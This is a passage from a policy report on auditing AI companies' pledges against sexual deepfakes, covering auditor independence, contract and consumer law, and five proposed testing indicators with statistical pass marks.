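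Specialists in testing AI models know more about the technology but often have personal ties to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports criticism of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models and investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. AI companies reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

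A government body isn't necessarily independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House's relationship with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre has raised concerns because the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

To check a pledge on sexual images, an auditor would mainly need to be good at designing varied requests, judging the pictures and calculating the uncertainty. A few hundred attempts can expose a badly false claim, but confirming a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes thousands of attempts.

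The pledge should also limit each company's influence over its audit. Signatories could pay into a shared fund, which an outside body could use to hire an auditor for each company. The auditor would publish the report and state in it what it was not allowed to examine.

### Contracts and consumer law

A government, school or hospital that buys an AI product can make the pledge's tests a condition of the contract. In the United States, a supplier that lies about meeting such a condition may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Such conditions give large software companies a reason to comply but have no effect on nudify apps, because public bodies don't buy them. They may not affect a supplier's other products either. European procurement rules, for example, require conditions to be linked to what the authority is buying, so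 a ministry buying a text assistant may be unable to demand safeguards on the supplier's photo editor.

Consumer law can apply even when a pledge is voluntary. The FTC can act against a company for a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, including a charge that it had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary advertising code. The FTC could seek a fine because Google was already under an order from an earlier privacy case. For a first offence, a company without such an order might face only an order rather than a fine.

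Under the European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices, a trader can be acting misleadingly if it tells customers that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment has to be firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration, and the breach has to be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy.

These tests are hard to apply to vague promises. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to apply principles "as appropriate", the wording Meta used for Safety by Design. A specific statement, such as "We made 3,000 test attempts on this product before release", is either true or false. Companies' lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording, and drafters should expect them to resist precise numbers.

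Sexual deepfakes raise another difficulty because the person in the picture often isn't a customer and never relied on the company's claim. The case is stronger if the claim also appears where customers choose the product, such as its app store page, because parents might rely on it there. A pledge should therefore require companies to publish their main results on each product's page. It should also require a signed annual statement of what the company has done, since a false statement about the past is easier to prove than an insincere promise about the future.

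### Five indicators for one promise

A company can't keep the promise "We will prevent sexual deepfakes" if it means that no such image will ever get through. The table turns the promise into five indicators for a company that offers image generators and photo editors. The pass marks are proposals that drafters would need to negotiate.

| Indicator | Source | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests every product that can make or alter realistic images of people | Its product list, compared with its published test reports | A report from the past six months for every product |
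| Each product resists attempts to make sexual images | An outside tester's secret requests, using invented or consenting adults | At most one success in 4,750 attempts |
| Each product still accepts lawful work | The same tester's 1,000 lawful requests, such as swimwear adverts and anatomy drawings | At most 50 refusals |
| Few sexual images of real people reach users | An auditor's random sample of 30,000 delivered images, blurred where possible | None in the sample |
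| Victims get a prompt decision | 40 test complaints, made with the help of consenting adults | A decision within 24 hours on at least 38 |

The first indicator prevents a company from reporting only on its flagship model. Meeting the second gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A product needs a considerably lower rate than that to pass reliably. If one attempt in 3,000 succeeds, the product passes only about half the time, but at one in 10,000 it passes 92 per cent of the time.

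The fourth measures what happens in ordinary use, which may differ from what testers try. Finding no sexual images of real people among 30,000 delivered images would give 95 per cent confidence that they make up fewer than one in 10,000 of all delivered images. At five seconds per image, the review would take about 42 hours. Reviewers would count every realistic sexual image of an apparently real person unless the company had proof of consent.

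A scorer shouldn't average the five results into one score. A company that passed the first, third and fifth indicators but failed the other two would score 60 per cent, above the average in the 2023 pledge study, while its products continued to make sexual images of real people. The scorer should publish each result separately and treat the promise as kept only if the company passes all five.

If a company had published no evidence, the scorer would record "no evidence" until the pledge's reporting deadline and a failure after it, because the company had promised to publish. If missing evidence never counted as a failure, the scoring would penalize companies for publishing. OpenAI's published image tests, with roughly one success in 193 attempts, would not meet the second pass mark, while a rival that published nothing would avoid a failing result.
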